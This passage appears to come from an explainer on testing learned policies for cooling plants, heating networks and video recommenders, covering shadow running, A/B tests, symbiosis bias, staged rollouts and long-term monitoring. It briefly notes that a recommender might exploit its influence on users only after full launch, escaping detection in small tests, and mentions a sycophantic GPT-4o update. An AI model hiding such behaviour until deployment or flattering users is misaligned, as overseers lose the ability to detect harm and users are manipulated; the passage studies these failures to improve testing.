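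Benchmarks for real equipment can have similar gaps. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) simulates in detail the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The reward for the cooling towers depends only on their electricity use, and the reward for the server cabinets depends only on temperature. A controller could score well on both while using more water or wearing out the valves.

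### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new policy receives live readings from a working system and chooses actions, which engineers record while the old policy controls the system. This puts nobody at risk because the new policy's actions are not carried out. It is a good way to find crashes, slow responses, misread sensors and actions outside the permitted range.

Shadow testing cannot reveal what a system's actions would lead to, because those actions are never carried out. Suppose a shadow controller for a heating network agrees with the current one on 95% of decisions, and each decision takes three minutes. If the disagreements are independent, there is a better than even chance of at least one within 14 decisions, or 42 minutes. After the first disagreement, the shadow controller is responding to a tank whose temperature would be different if it had been in control. Shadow testing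 a recommender likewise shows which partisan item it would choose first, but not what it would recommend to a viewer it had already polarised.

A live simulation can catch some problems, such as predictable overheating, before they happen. In the data-centre system that Zhang and colleagues built, sensors keep updating a simulated copy of the cooling plant. Several policies propose actions, the copy predicts the result of each, and the system corrects any that would break a limit. Experts can then approve the best action, change it or fall back on a cautious policy. However, the sensors only record conditions that occur in the plant, so the copy has been corrected least for the unusual conditions that a new policy might create.

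### Live tests

Engineers therefore have to run the new policy, usually on a random share of users. Hsu and colleagues call such A/B tests the gold standard because the users and the software are real. But an A/B test can still miss side effects in several ways.

Most tests are too short to reveal slow harm, so platforms rely on early measures that have predicted long-term outcomes. Suppose people who watch ten more minutes a day have been 2 percentage points more likely to stay for a year. A platform might then treat extra minutes in a two-week test as a sign that more people will stay. This works only if the minutes added by the new recommender are of the same kind as those in the earlier data. If it adds them by making people anxious, watch time could rise during the test and more people could leave afterwards. An early measure can also be biased toward the fault it is supposed to detect,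 as when OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

The groups in a test may not be separate either. Two recommenders usually learn from the same pool of data, so each can benefit or suffer from what the other does. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, and confirmed it in a large test on a global recommender. For example, one algorithm might use some of its recommendations to try out new videos while the other shows only proven hits. During the test, the second algorithm benefits from the first one's discoveries without trying out any new videos itself. It would lose that benefit after a full launch, when the first algorithm is no longer running.

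The same bias can hide tampering. If 1% of users get the new recommender and both versions train on everyone's data, 99% of the new version's training data comes from users it has not influenced. It may start to exploit its influence on users only after it replaces the old version.

Giving each version its own data would prevent this, but *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that full isolation is often infeasible. A version with 1% of users would also have only 1% of the data, which may be too little to learn the behaviour engineers are looking for. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the shared data but weighting each example so that every version trains on the mixture it would have produced alone. Accurate weights remove the bias, but like those in off-policy evaluation, they can only adjust examples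 that already exist.

A single plant cannot be split into two groups, so engineers run the controllers in turn, as in the cooling trials that alternated daily. The effects of one controller can then carry over into the other's turn. If a temperature difference halves every hour, less than 2% of it remains after six hours, so discarding data from the first few hours of each turn solves this problem. Discarding data does not help when the changes are permanent. If a platform showed everyone ten partisan items one week and ten balanced items the next, 65% of initially neutral viewers would be polarised at the end of each week, so comparing the two weeks would show no difference.

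A test detects only the side effects it measures, but measuring more of them raises the chance of a false alarm. If a platform checks for 20 kinds of harm and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a harmless policy has a 64% chance of triggering at least one, assuming the checks are independent. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real harm.

### Staged release and monitoring

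A staged release gives the new policy to, say, 1% of users, then 5%, 25% and everyone, and stops if something goes wrong. This limits harm that is common and appears quickly, but the early stages are too small to rule out rare harm. If none of the first 10,000 users is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 people on a platform with 100 million users.

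Stages also have to last longer than the harm takes to appear. If a rollout has four one-week stages and the harm takes two months to appear, everyone will have the new policy about a month before the first sign of trouble. Some harm does not appear on a small scale. A grid that can cope with 20,000 heat pumps starting at once will pass a trial with 10,000 thermostats, but it will fail when all 100,000 thermostats follow the same policy and start their heat pumps together.

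Monitoring continues after release, when there are enough users to reveal rarer harms. Larger changes can be detected sooner. If a platform normally receives 100 complaints a day, chance alone will move that number by about 10 either way. A policy that causes 20 extra complaints a day exceeds this variation by a factor of two after one day, while one that causes 5 extra takes about 16 days to stand out as clearly.

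If everyone gets the new policy, engineers can't easily tell its effects from those of an election or a cold winter. They can instead keep a small group on the old policy for months or years as a comparison. This is the most practical way to detect slow changes in people's attitudes, if the platform surveys both groups. But the group on the old policy still sees videos that creators have adapted to the new one, so the comparison leaves out that part of the effect.

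A warning is also of limited use if it comes after the damage. Engineers can restore an old policy within a day, but that doesn't repair a worn engine or reverse a viewer's polarisation, so they need to monitor early signs of harm. In the Darmstadt simulation, the learned controller started the heat and power units much more often than the rule-based controller did. Counting starts on a real engine could reveal such a change within days, years before the engine failed. Nobody has yet identified an early sign of changing opinions that is as easy to count.
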